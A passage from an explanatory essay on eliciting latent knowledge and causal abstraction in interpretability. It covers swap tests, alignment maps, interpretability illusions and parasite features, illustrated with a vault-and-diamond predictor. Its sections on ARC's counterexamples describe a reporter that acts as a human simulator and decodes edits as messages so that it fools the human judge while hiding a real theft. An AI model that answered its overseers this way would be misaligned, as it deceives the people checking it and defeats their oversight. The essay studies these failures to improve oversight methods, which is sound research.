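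Simpler rules made the edits fail even where the probe was perfect. In the fourth row, each square can only ever hold pieces of one colour, so the network does not need to represent a piece's colour separately from its square. Changing the colour in the network's activations has almost no effect on its predictions.

The disc experiment is a closer analogy to the vault example. Two discs move at constant speed in front of an observer, and each frame records what 128 rays hit. The edit is meant to move one disc. After a probe edit at full strength, the probe reads the new position exactly, but the predicted frame hardly changes. Editing with the inverse map does move the disc in the predicted frame, but Brodjian and colleagues' analysis suggests that it does so by writing a partly finished picture of the next frame. Likewise, an edit that seemed to set the diamond's position could instead be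 setting P, the appearance variable.

They explain this with the idea that a network needs to keep only the smallest summary of the past that lets it predict its observations as well as possible. This summary can leave out distinctions that exist in the world. If appearances are enough for prediction, the network may never compute D, and then there is no D for a search to find.

Given this explanation, one possible remedy is to change the viewpoint from frame to frame and make the network settle on an internal state before it receives the next viewpoint. When Brodjian and colleagues did this, the index for probe edits rose from +0.21 to +0.55 with eight rays, and by a smaller amount with 128. Training on five fixed viewpoints at once did not help; the index stayed at +0.02. One viewpoint that changes unpredictably might therefore be more useful than several fixed ones.

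Most of these tests checked only the next prediction. In a follow-up on the discs, an inverse-map edit scored +0.61 at first and −0.63 one step later. The network was a transformer, which rereads its earlier input at every step, and the earlier frames, which still showed the disc on its old path, outweighed the single new frame. As with the torn screen, the edit changed a conclusion but left the evidence for it in place.

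The edit lasted when Brodjian and colleagues also rewrote the earlier frames to agree with it. That required calculating the disc's motion backwards, which is easy for discs moving at constant speed and much harder for an event like a burglary. Rewriting the earlier frames also tests a different change, because it puts the disc on the new path all along, whereas an intervention moves the disc now and leaves its past unchanged.

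A recurrent network carries its state from step to step and doesn't go back to earlier inputs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, studied one that predicts how two objects move and collide. They changed an object's velocity with a single edit along four directions in the network's 192-dimensional state, and the network continued the altered motion for 12 steps without further input. Its training data had included examples of this kind of change, so a predictor trained without them might not respond as well. Edits to an object's position failed the controls for specificity.

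### Letting the reporter define the intervention

Demski responds to causality inversions by asking what the predictor's model of the world implies about a counterfactual, instead of what happens when we alter the predictor's computation. But this requires translating between the question and the predictor's internal state, which is what the reporter is supposed to do.

Christiano and colleagues had already tried to use the order of computation more directly. With the torn screen, a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that there was a theft, whereas a human simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the theft will show on video. They therefore considered penalising reporters that rely on late parts of the computation. But if the robber is again one who steals only after fooling the camera, the predictor can compute that the human will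 see nothing wrong before it computes whether there will be a theft, and the penalty wrongly favours the human simulator.

Demski's proposal tests how a reporter's answers change together. It won a prize in the contest that ARC held in early 2022, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes it roughly as follows:

1. Run the predictor on some situation and let a human question the reporter.
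2. Pick one question and a different answer to it. If the reporter said that the diamond is on the pedestal, the new answer could be that it is gone.
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what changed.
5. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state.
6. Have a human judge whether the answers are plausible, given the change.

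In Demski's own account, the reporter must answer each question separately, without being told which change the human requested. The human doesn't have to know what really happened in the original run. Anyone can ask for a perfectly hidden theft and say what should follow, even though nobody could label one from the video.

Suppose the human asks for a state in which the diamond is gone and the picture looks normal. A direct translator reads the predictor's own variables, so the change sets S and T to 1. The predictor recomputes D as 0 and V as 1. When asked about the details, the reporter gives consistent answers: a thief has taken the diamond, someone has tampered with the camera, and the video shows a diamond.

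A human simulator cannot meet this request in the vault model. Its answer always matches what the picture shows, so it never outputs that the diamond is gone when the forecast has a normal picture.

Even a simpler request can cause trouble for a human simulator. Suppose there is a scale under the pedestal, the simulator bases its answer on the forecast picture, and the human asks for a run in which the diamond is gone. The smallest change that makes the simulator report the diamond gone is to the picture itself. The picture comes at the end of the computation, so nothing else changes, and the human would notice that the scale still registers the diamond's weight.

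The proposal needs care when the predictor reasons backwards, from a clue to its cause. If the human asks what would follow if there had been no theft behind the torn screen, the smallest change may set S to 0. The predictor then recomputes D and the later video, but not the clue, which came earlier in its computation. An honest reporter would then report that there was no theft but that the pedestal seen through the hole is empty, and the human would penalise it. Instead of the smallest edit, Demski asks the reporter to modify the predictor so that it reasons as if the intervention had happened. This requires the reporter to change how the predictor reasons as well as read its conclusions.

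### An edit that works as a message

In the first of ARC's two counterexamples, the predictor keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. Where it stores a given fact depends on what else it has detected and in what order, so the claim about the diamond may be on the third line in one run and the ninetieth in another. No reporter can rely on a fixed set of variables for this predictor, because it has to search the list each time.

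It is then unclear what the smallest change should be. Inserting "not" into the sentence "the diamond is on the pedestal" is a tiny edit, but it would leave unchanged any other sentences in the list that the predictor may have derived from the original one. Distributed alignment search would also work poorly here, because it looks for the same directions in every run.

In the second counterexample, the reporter treats the edit as a message. It always checks one part of the predictor's state, which ARC calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter acts as a human simulator. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of a counterfactual, such as "the diamond is gone and someone has doctored the camera". It then gives the answers a human would give after watching the video and being told this.

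Writing a short message is a smaller change than altering the predictor's beliefs about a theft and everything connected with it, so the search for the smallest change chooses the message. The reporter's answers will also be consistent with each other, because it is simulating someone who knows what the human judge knows. But when a real thief hides a theft, the signal contains no message, and the reporter's answer will be that the diamond is safe.

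Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out methods that look inside the predictor, but the second counterexample shows how a reporter could pass even a test based on such methods by modelling the judge. The edit lets researchers control the reporter's answers through a pathway unrelated to how the predictor represents diamonds. Similarly, a flexible alignment search can find a pathway that a network doesn't normally use.

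Demski had noticed the same weakness and suggested a possible fix: training might penalise a reporter for always reading the same part of the predictor. The bad reporter always gets its instructions from one part, whereas an honest reporter should read different parts for different questions.

A bad reporter could avoid this penalty by using a different part of the state for each question, or by spreading copies of the message through the state. The penalty could also affect honest reporters. If the predictor keeps an unordered list of claims, an honest reporter may have to search the whole list for every question, and so read the same part of the state each time.

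We could let the reporter choose which activations to read as it goes along, and penalise it only for how many it reads. ARC replies that determining what the human will believe sometimes requires fewer activations than determining what is true. In those cases, the penalty favours the human simulator.

The judge could also check the predictor's own forecast. If the requested change is that the diamond disappears from an ordinary run, the recomputed video should show an empty pedestal. A reporter that only writes a message in an otherwise unused part of the state would fail this check, because the video would still show the diamond. But a reporter that also edits the forecast whenever the change should be visible would pass. If the requested change is a hidden theft, the video should stay the same, so a message alone is enough to pass. To catch the reporter in that case, a researcher could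 remove the tampering inside the predictor and see whether the diamond is still in the forecast, but that requires finding T without the reporter's help.

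## What an approximate match leaves undecided

An exact abstraction can merge low-level values only if they have the same effects, which is why it failed for the camera that missed cell 2. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls this requirement the abstract invariance condition.

Trained networks rarely meet this standard, because training rewards correct outputs whether or not the internal variables are tidy. A network can give the correct output for every input while its later layers respond to details that the high-level model leaves out, as happened in the small network that found the larger of two numbers.

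Xia and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with insurance. Two plans are cheap, but an insurer approves 90% of claims under the first and only 10% under the second, so "give the customer a cheap plan" has no single effect. They propose treating it as a random choice between the two plans, which makes the effect definite but dependent on how common each plan is. The average approval rate is 74% at a company where four in five cheap plans are of the first kind, and 26% at one where four in five are of the second.

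### Worst case and average

To measure how far a match falls short, we need a distance between high-level states. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* leaves the choice of distance to the researcher, who can give no weight to variables that don't matter for the purpose at hand. The strictest measure then takes the largest distance between the two routes, intervening before translating and translating before intervening:

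error = max d(τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i))),

where the maximum runs over every starting condition u and every allowed intervention i, and τ_U is whichever translation of starting conditions makes the result smallest. An error of 0 means that the abstraction is exact. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, also use a maximum, taken over all the sets of variables that someone could intervene on or observe.

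Measuring error by the worst case can be too strict. Someone could bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and a model that includes only the room's temperature would then make bad predictions. But a heater with a fan hardly ever does this. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* therefore also defines an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way to carry out a high-level intervention such as "set the room to 70°F". The error is then averaged over those ways, weighted by their probabilities. Another measure is the probability that the error exceeds a chosen size.

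Geiger and colleagues describe all such measures with three choices: how to compare two states, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarize the results. In one of their examples, a model rounds numbers down to the nearest ten before adding them. For 17 + 25 it computes 10 + 20 = 30, although the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. Its error is always 0 or 10. If all last digits are equally likely, the error is 10 in 45% of cases, so the average error is 4.5, although no single error is that size.

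Interchange intervention accuracy fits the same scheme. The comparison gives 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the summary is the average over whichever swaps the researcher tests.

In the four-cell vault, the average and worst-case errors can be very different. Suppose again that the camera covers cell 1 but misses cell 2, and that the high-level model is V = D. Count a wrong prediction about the video as an error of 1. If people who put the diamond in the vault choose cell 2 only once in 100 times, the average error for "set D to 1" is 0.01. The worst-case error is 1, because the model is wrong whenever the diamond is in cell 2. The average also depends on where people put the diamond. If the owner moves the pedestal to cell 2, the average error rises to 1, even though the model and the camera haven't changed.

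### How the test pairs decide the ranking

Suppose a search of the vault's predictor finds two candidates for the diamond variable. One is really P, the appearance variable. The other is D, but the search has located it imperfectly, so 5 in every 1,000 swaps go wrong, whatever the situation.

Since D and P differ only under tampering, most swaps give the same video whichever one is copied. Copying D gives a different video from copying P only if the source is a hidden theft and the base has no tampering, or if the source is an open theft and the base has tampering.

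If 5% of runs include a theft and 1% include tampering, independently, these pairs make up about 1 in 1,000 of all pairs (2 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.99). P therefore scores 99.9% as a candidate for D, which is higher than the real D's score.

| Test pairs | P | D, imperfectly located |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering in either run | 100% | 99.5% |
| Random pairs of runs | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| All combinations of the four situations, equally often | 75% | 99.5% |
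| Only pairs for which D and P predict different videos | 0% | 99.5% |

The network and the candidates are the same in every row. Only the test pairs change, and they reverse the ranking.

A researcher might also never see P fail. A test of 1,000 random pairs has a 37% chance of including none of the pairs that separate the two variables. With 80 pairs, the number Prakash and colleagues used in each of their experiments on belief, the chance is 92%.

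Switching to the worst case would not help here, because both candidates fail on at least one pair and so get the maximum error. The difference is that D's errors are scattered, while P's all involve tampering. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some kinds of input and less faithfulness on others. For the vault, perfect faithfulness matters most on hidden thefts.

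Researchers can try to remedy this by testing more of the rare pairs, as in the last two rows. However, every pair in the last row contains a run with tampering, and if the labellers miss it, the scores in that row become 100% for P and 0.5% for D. Researchers can add pairs with tampering that they recognise or have staged, but not pairs in which a thief has fooled them.

### Looking inside the average

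In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask what it means if 70% of swaps succeed. The hypothesis could be mostly right or completely misleading about the network. Earlier work looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds, but Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid because a single failure counts as total failure.

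Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. In each layer, they then used distributed alignment search to look for seven quantities: each number by itself, the sum of each pair, and the total. They could find all three separate numbers up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. The layers in between matched the sums of pairs imperfectly. The sum of the first two numbers matched best, probably because the model reads from left to right and can't use the third number while processing the second.

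The total scored 100% in every layer, but this score doesn't show how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues call the total the trivial model because it specifies only that the network gets from the inputs to the right answer.

One interpretation of the imperfect scores is that a layer can be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. A combined causal model allows for this by assigning each input to one of several simpler models. For example, when adding three numbers, it might start with the first two if the first number is at most 3, start with the last two if that number is between 4 and 6, and otherwise add all three at once.

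Pîslar and colleagues run swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs to find out which inputs belong to which model. For each simple model, they start with the inputs that succeed in the most swaps and add more as long as the group's accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its model, then repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end go to the trivial model. The share of inputs assigned to the other models measures the strength of the hypothesis.

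Strength and accuracy trade off against each other. Assigning every input to the trivial model always gives 100% accuracy but explains nothing. In the addition task, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required accuracy was 90% or more. The second task was to evaluate logical formulas with two variables, an "and" or an "or", and up to three negations, which gives 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, at 100% accuracy, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

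When the required accuracy was only 80%, every model, single or combined, covered all 64 inputs. The models differ in which intermediate variables the network is supposed to compute, so a researcher who accepted 80% would have no reason to prefer one model to another.

Coverage is also an average, and it can mislead in the same way. In the vault example, we could claim that P is the diamond variable in runs without tampering and make no claim about the others. This hypothesis would be 100% accurate and cover 99% of runs, but it would leave out every hidden theft.

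It therefore matters which inputs a hypothesis leaves out. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to describe these inputs in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They look for groups of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs pass the swap test in both directions, then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to such a group.

In their first example, they trained GPT-2 small to compute a formula of the form "(A and B) or C" and searched for the place where it stores the answer. One place in layer 7 held only C but scored 0.78, which made it look like a noisy version of the answer. Whenever "A and B" is false, the answer equals C, so copying C has the same effect as copying the answer. The well-matched group consisted mostly of such inputs, which showed what the hypothesis had missed. The appearance of the diamond in the vault has the same structure, because P is "D or T" and so equals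 D whenever T is 0.

Two tests on language models gave similar results. In the first, the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2 read ten short descriptions, such as who filled which cup with what, and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by using the description's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs passed the swap test overall, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three positions and the last. A classifier then picked out new questions that the hypothesis should fit. Swaps on these questions were 90% accurate when the classifier used the position and 98% accurate when it used features from the model's activations.

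The second test, on a subspace of a Llama model that supposedly held a city's language, had an accuracy of only 14.3%. Li and colleagues found that swaps worked about 98% of the time between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones, but failed between cities with different languages. Even the 98% is weak evidence that the subspace holds language, because a swap between two cities that share a language should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also pass.

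For the vault, such a classifier could warn that a new run resembles runs where the match fails. But Li and colleagues tested their classifiers on new inputs of the same kind as the old ones, and a thief with a new trick would produce a different kind of input.

### The next input

A high-level model can get a perfect score and still be wrong about which input causes the output. Jørgensen's *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are equal in every case under consideration, only one of which affects the output. A high-level model in which the other input is the cause can still satisfy the definition of a causal abstraction, because all the required interventions give matching results.

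We can adapt this to the vault. Suppose the predictor receives footage from two cameras that have always agreed. It computes D from the first camera and ignores the second. A high-level model in which D depends on the second camera passes every test, including every swap of D between runs. Then a thief doctors only the second camera's footage. The high-level model predicts that the forecast will show a diamond, but the forecast shows an empty pedestal.

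If the two inputs are always equal, both models give the same outputs, but a description with the wrong cause still gets the computation wrong. Jørgensen argues that matching outputs don't make the abstraction good enough, because interpretability aims to find out how a network computes its outputs, partly to predict what it will do with new inputs.

A commenter on the post argued that the difficulty is more general, because causal models always depend on assumptions about the inputs. For any network and any abstraction that is valid on a finite set of inputs, another network exists that behaves identically on that set but differently on one further input, so no finite set of tests can guarantee the next result. Jørgensen agreed, found this unsurprising, and suggested that researchers work out which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

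Another commenter defended explanations that hold only for some inputs. The commenter argued that networks learn shortcuts that work for typical inputs and fail on specially constructed ones, and that an explanation of typical behaviour should be allowed to describe these shortcuts if it states its condition. In the puzzle, the condition is that the two inputs are equal. Jørgensen replied that adding the condition would make the predictions correct but would not make the high-level model a good explanation of the mechanism.

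Stating the condition is good practice, and in the puzzle anyone can check whether it holds. Checking is harder for the vault's owner, because P can stand in for D only if nobody has tampered with the camera, and the owner needs to find out whether anyone has.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The argument about the next input rules out a guarantee, but located variables may still be reliable in practice. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such variables help to predict when a language model will answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to find the variables. They used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and five tasks, including judging whether a price lies in a given range. For the unfamiliar inputs, they changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency,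 the wording or the language.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies a variable's activations from the new input into the model's runs on several inputs it is known to answer correctly. If the model has computed the variable in its usual way, the outputs should change as the high-level model predicts. The more often they do, the higher the estimated probability that the model's answer to the new input is correct.

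The score is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gets 0.5. In the price task, a probe trained on the last token of the question scored 0.955 on familiar inputs but 0.627 after a change in the currency format. Counterfactual simulation fell from 0.907 to 0.856. It scored highest in 8 of the 10 unfamiliar conditions, and its average score in them was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

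This is good evidence that variables found by intervention can remain informative when the inputs change. However, none of these changes altered the task, whereas a new kind of tampering changes how the picture is produced. Huang and colleagues also found that high interchange intervention accuracy did not ensure good predictions. Predictive power rose with accuracy at first, but not once accuracy was close to 1. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the output but still predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

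Good predictions don't prove that a variable has the right causal role. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares the attention patterns of many trained networks, which determine what parts of the input each network draws on. It finds that some of these patterns predict whether a network will apply a hierarchical rule to new inputs, but interventions suggest that the same patterns suppress the behaviour they predict.

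Counterfactual simulation would be attractive for the vault because it can use the network's own output as the expected result, so nobody has to label the new run. We would copy the candidate for D from the new run into runs known to be free of tampering, then compare the resulting videos with the new run's forecast. In a hidden theft, the forecast shows a diamond, but copying the real D would produce an empty pedestal. This mismatch would reveal the theft, provided the predictor still stores D in the same subspace under a new kind of tampering. Copying P would produce a diamond, matching the forecast, so an owner who had chosen P for its 99.9% score would get no warning.

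## How flexible mappings find variables the network does not use

The alignment map, like the test pairs, can make a wrong candidate score well. Distributed alignment search (DAS) only rotates a network's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible recoding. A flexible enough recoding can supply a variable that the network doesn't have.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves how far this goes. If the alignment map can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The theorem covers abstraction as researchers test it in practice, with interchange interventions. It makes five assumptions:

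- The possible inputs form a countable set, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts, and of digital images with a fixed resolution.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. This is almost certain for a transformer with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer would make the rest of the network give that output.
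- The network has enough neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order of computation, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

None of these assumptions concerns how the network solves the task.

### A map that contains the answers

The vault example can illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose the predictor's inputs come only from the four situations of the vault model, numbered in their original order: nothing has happened (1), tampering while the diamond is still there (2), open theft (3), and theft hidden by a doctored picture (4). We want to "find" the diamond variable D in some layer.

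We choose a map that recodes the layer's activations as two numbers, each equal to the situation's number. The four ordinary runs become (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). We then declare the first number the diamond variable, where 1 and 2 mean "present" and 3 and 4 mean "gone".

Copying the first number from one run into another creates a mixed pair such as (3, 1). No ordinary run produces this pair, so we can map it to any unused activations that make the predictor output the high-level model's forecast.

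| Source | Base | Mixed pair | D from the source | T in the base | Required forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open theft | Nothing has happened | (3, 1) | 0 | 0 | empty |
| Hidden theft | Nothing has happened | (4, 1) | 0 | 0 | empty |
| Open theft | Tampering, diamond still there | (3, 2) | 0 | 1 | diamond |
| Nothing has happened | Open theft | (1, 3) | 1 | 0 | diamond |

Of the twelve mixed pairs, three need an empty pedestal and nine need a diamond. Once we assign different activations to each, every swap succeeds and D has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. But the predictor only had to tell the situations apart and be able to produce both pictures, because our map contains the knowledge of which situations are thefts and what should follow from them.

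The full proof does this one layer at a time, for any countable set of inputs. It gives every state that can occur a different code in each coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the whole state. This is possible because there are uncountably many real numbers, which also means there are always unused activations left for each output.

The fifth assumption matters only for runs without a swap. In those runs, the map recodes the activations and then restores them, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. IIA counts only runs with a swap, where the map can determine the output. A network that cannot do the task might therefore still get a high IIA score.

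### High scores for untrained networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training would find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tests whether training can find one, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. Adding layers or widening them makes these maps more powerful.

The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task, which asks whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. In a trained network, rotations again failed to find the two equality relations in the third layer. The non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer, so the result no longer showed where the network computes them. In a network with random weights, the most powerful maps still had an IIA of over 80%, compared with a baseline of about 50%.

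No kind of map found the identity of the first object. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, although further tests suggested that the activations did contain the identity. The maps were probably too small to use it.

The second task, indirect object identification, was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The tests used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task.

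With non-linear maps, the alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

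The clearest test used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where each letter stands for whether two objects are equal. One algorithm first computes "a and b" and "b and c" separately. The other first computes "b" and "a or c" separately. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second.

Linear maps gave a perfect score to each network's real algorithm and only about 0.75 and 0.65 to the rival algorithm. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. The networks were the same in both tests, so the extra flexibility removed the evidence about which algorithm each one used.

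### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem since the 1980s. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a simple view of computation, almost any object runs almost any program. Suppose a program passes through three states, and a rock warming in the sun has a different temperature in each of three successive minutes. If we pair the temperatures with the states in order, then on this view the rock has run the program.

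David Chalmers replied that an object must also have parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them. The rock fails because nothing in it corresponds to changing one of the program's variables and leaving the others alone. Causal abstraction includes this requirement, so Geiger and colleagues, in their work on computational explanation, regard the new theorem as a stronger version of the old argument. The theorem shows that even when the map must also match the effects of interventions, an unrestricted map lets a network implement every algorithm that fits its behavior.

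They accept this conclusion. In their view, a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map lets us control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behavior. They think a map of this kind would be about as much as we could ask for if we wanted to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs. But we usually want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training.

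Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare the results. If the child has learned to compare relations, the same ability should work for a pair of arrows. That requires something in the child to classify the arrows as "same" or "different". Geiger and colleagues argue that an algorithm helps us predict such cases only if its variables correspond to states the system itself uses.

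This answer suits the vault because the owner cares about the next theft, and our map with four codes has no entry for a fifth situation. But the answer also means that causal role, as swap tests measure it, isn't enough to define the diamond variable. Geiger and colleagues conclude the same about representations in general when the aim is to explain behavior not yet observed. They leave open which maps to allow, and expect this to depend on the kind of system and task.

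### A direction made from two halves

Linear maps are a natural restriction because they cannot store an arbitrary list of answers, but they can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an illusion that needs only one direction in a network's activations.

Swapping activations along a direction changes the output correctly only if the activations differ along it between the two inputs and later layers respond to it. The illusion arises when a direction has both properties only because it is the sum of two directions that each have one. Along the "disconnected" direction, the activations differ between the inputs, but later layers don't respond to it. Changing the activations along the "dormant" direction would change the output, but they are the same for both inputs.

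Two neurons are enough for an example. The first is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, and later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both inputs, and the output depends only on this neuron. The activations are therefore (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. We now swap along the diagonal direction

v = (1, 1)/√2.

The value along v is 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, a difference of √2. Copying A's value into B adds √2 × v, which is (1, 1), and gives

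(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second neuron is now 1, a value it never has in either ordinary run, and the output changes. Copying both neurons from A would give (1, 0) and leave the output the same, so the swap only appears to have transferred a variable from A to B. Makelov and colleagues point out that we can also describe this as two directions whose effects normally cancel. Swapping along only one of them stops the effects from cancelling.

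Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in practice with DAS. In the task with Juana and Kristi, DAS located a direction that seemed to encode a name's position. The direction was in the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. An MLP expands the activations into a longer list and then compresses them again. The compression discards many directions, so disconnected ones are easy to find. The researchers expect such illusory directions in most MLP layers that lie between two parts of a network when one part passes a feature to the other.

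The same effect appears in factual recall, where a model completes sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the model's weights. This may explain why researchers had earlier been able to change a fact by editing a layer that didn't seem to store it.

Wu and colleagues disputed the argument in 2024. According to *Parasite Features*, they replied that a network's real variable need not line up exactly with what later layers read, so using an ignored direction doesn't by itself make an intervention wrong. If the activations in the example were instead (1, 1) for A and (−1, −1) for B, the variable would lie along the diagonal, even though later layers would still ignore the first neuron. A swap along the diagonal would then turn B's activations into exactly A's.

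The reply shows that finding an ignored component is not enough to identify an illusion. The first example still differs, however, because its second neuron never varied until someone intervened.

### Joining two unrelated features

*Parasite Features* shows that a similar problem can occur without dormant or ignored directions. An alignment map can create a candidate variable, called a parasite feature, by reading from a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some feature, and writing to a steering direction, which controls some part of the output. The network may use both directions, but for unrelated purposes.

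The main example is the hypothesis that a model follows a rule English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are". A competent language model does not follow this rule, but it probably has a direction that separates men from women, which it needs for pronouns, and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

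Swapping one coordinate under an invertible linear map always has the effect

h_new = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w,

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, r is the direction from which the map reads, and w is the direction to which it writes. In a rotation, r and w are the same. A general linear map only requires r · w = 1, so r can be the gender direction while w contains a large amount of the verb direction.

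Suppose the gender reading is between −1.1 and −0.9 for masculine subjects and between 0.9 and 1.1 for feminine ones. The verb is singular when the verb value is below −1 and plural when it is above 1, and every test sentence has a verb value between −3 and −2. We choose a map that changes the verb value by three times the difference in gender readings. Copying from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then raises the verb value by at least 3 × 1.8 = 5.4. Even a sentence that starts at −3 reaches at least 2.4, which makes the verb plural. The readings of two sentences about men differ by at most 0.2, so copying between them changes the verb value by at most 0.6. The value stays below −1, so the verb remains singular.

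The theorem generalises this calculation. It uses five quantities:

- δ is the margin between the classes: the gender reading is always above δ or below −δ.
- s is the spread, the largest difference in readings within one class.
- θ is the threshold that the steering value must cross, in either direction, to fix the output.
- m is the largest size of the steering value in ordinary runs.
- g is the smallest gap between that size and the threshold.

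If the map multiplies differences in the reading by λ, swaps between classes always work when 2δλ > m + θ, and swaps within a class are harmless when sλ < g. A suitable λ exists if

g/s > (m + θ)/(2δ).

If this condition holds and the two directions are not parallel, a linear map can pass every swap test. In the example, g/s is 5 and the right side is about 2.2. The condition can hold whether or not the network connects gender with verb number.

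A rotation is harder to exploit because it can't amplify the difference in readings. It has to read and write along one direction that combines the two, which transmits only half of the difference. *Parasite Features* proves a version of the theorem for rotations, but the inputs must be much further apart. The margin δ must exceed m + θ, and the total variation within each class, along both directions, must be less than 2g. The sentences in the example don't meet the first requirement, since their margin is 0.9 and m + θ is 4.

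### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

*Parasite Features* used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates all the activations, applies a linear transformation to just two of the resulting coordinates, and then swaps one of them. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, it made the subject's gender control the verb's number on sentence pairs not used to train the map.

The same thing happened in other models. In Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the best swap using a flexible map made the verb form chosen by the false rule about 17 times more probable relative to the other form. The best swap using an ordinary rotation still made it about 8 times more probable. In GPT-2 medium, the factor was about 12 for both kinds of map, so rotations may also find parasite features in some models.

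Finding the rule about gender does no harm, because nobody would take it seriously. The second experiment concerns a variable that researchers had expected to find. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might first compute whether the last digits require carrying a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into this sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. In the *MIB* benchmark, DAS did poorly on this variable.

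The more flexible map succeeded, but three further checks suggest that it did not find a real carry variable that rotations were too weak to detect. Without these checks, a researcher could easily have concluded that it had.

The researchers first looked at the two coordinates directly. They moved sums to points all over this plane and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. Unedited sums lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. By contrast, when the researchers looked at a feature that the Pythia model does use, the link between a singular or plural subject and its verb, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

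The second check was ablation, which here means removing the two coordinates from the activations. This lowered Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions instead left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 percentage points, so the candidate mattered slightly more than random dimensions. But 45% of such sums need a carry if the digits are random, so a network that relied on this variable should have made far more mistakes without it.

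The ablation result is strong evidence, although not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

In the third check, the researchers trained maps to make the carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. For every number, the map worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition uses a carry worth any of these amounts, so the success with 10 is weak evidence of how Llama adds. The model may still have a real carry variable that it encodes non-linearly.

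### A diamond variable that watches the door

Suppose the predictor tracks the diamond correctly and has a real variable D. It also records whether anyone has come through the door, which it uses to forecast shadows in the picture but not to work out where the diamond is. In every run with reliable labels, someone comes through the door if and only if there is a theft.

An alignment map could read the door variable and write to D. If we copy this candidate from an open theft into an ordinary run, the map changes D to 0 and the pedestal in the forecast becomes empty. If the base run has tampering, D still changes to 0, but the doctored picture hides the change, as the high-level model predicts. The candidate has all of D's effects because it acts through D, so it behaves correctly even when the researcher also sets the tampering variable T to 0, or when the owner adds a scale under the pedestal.

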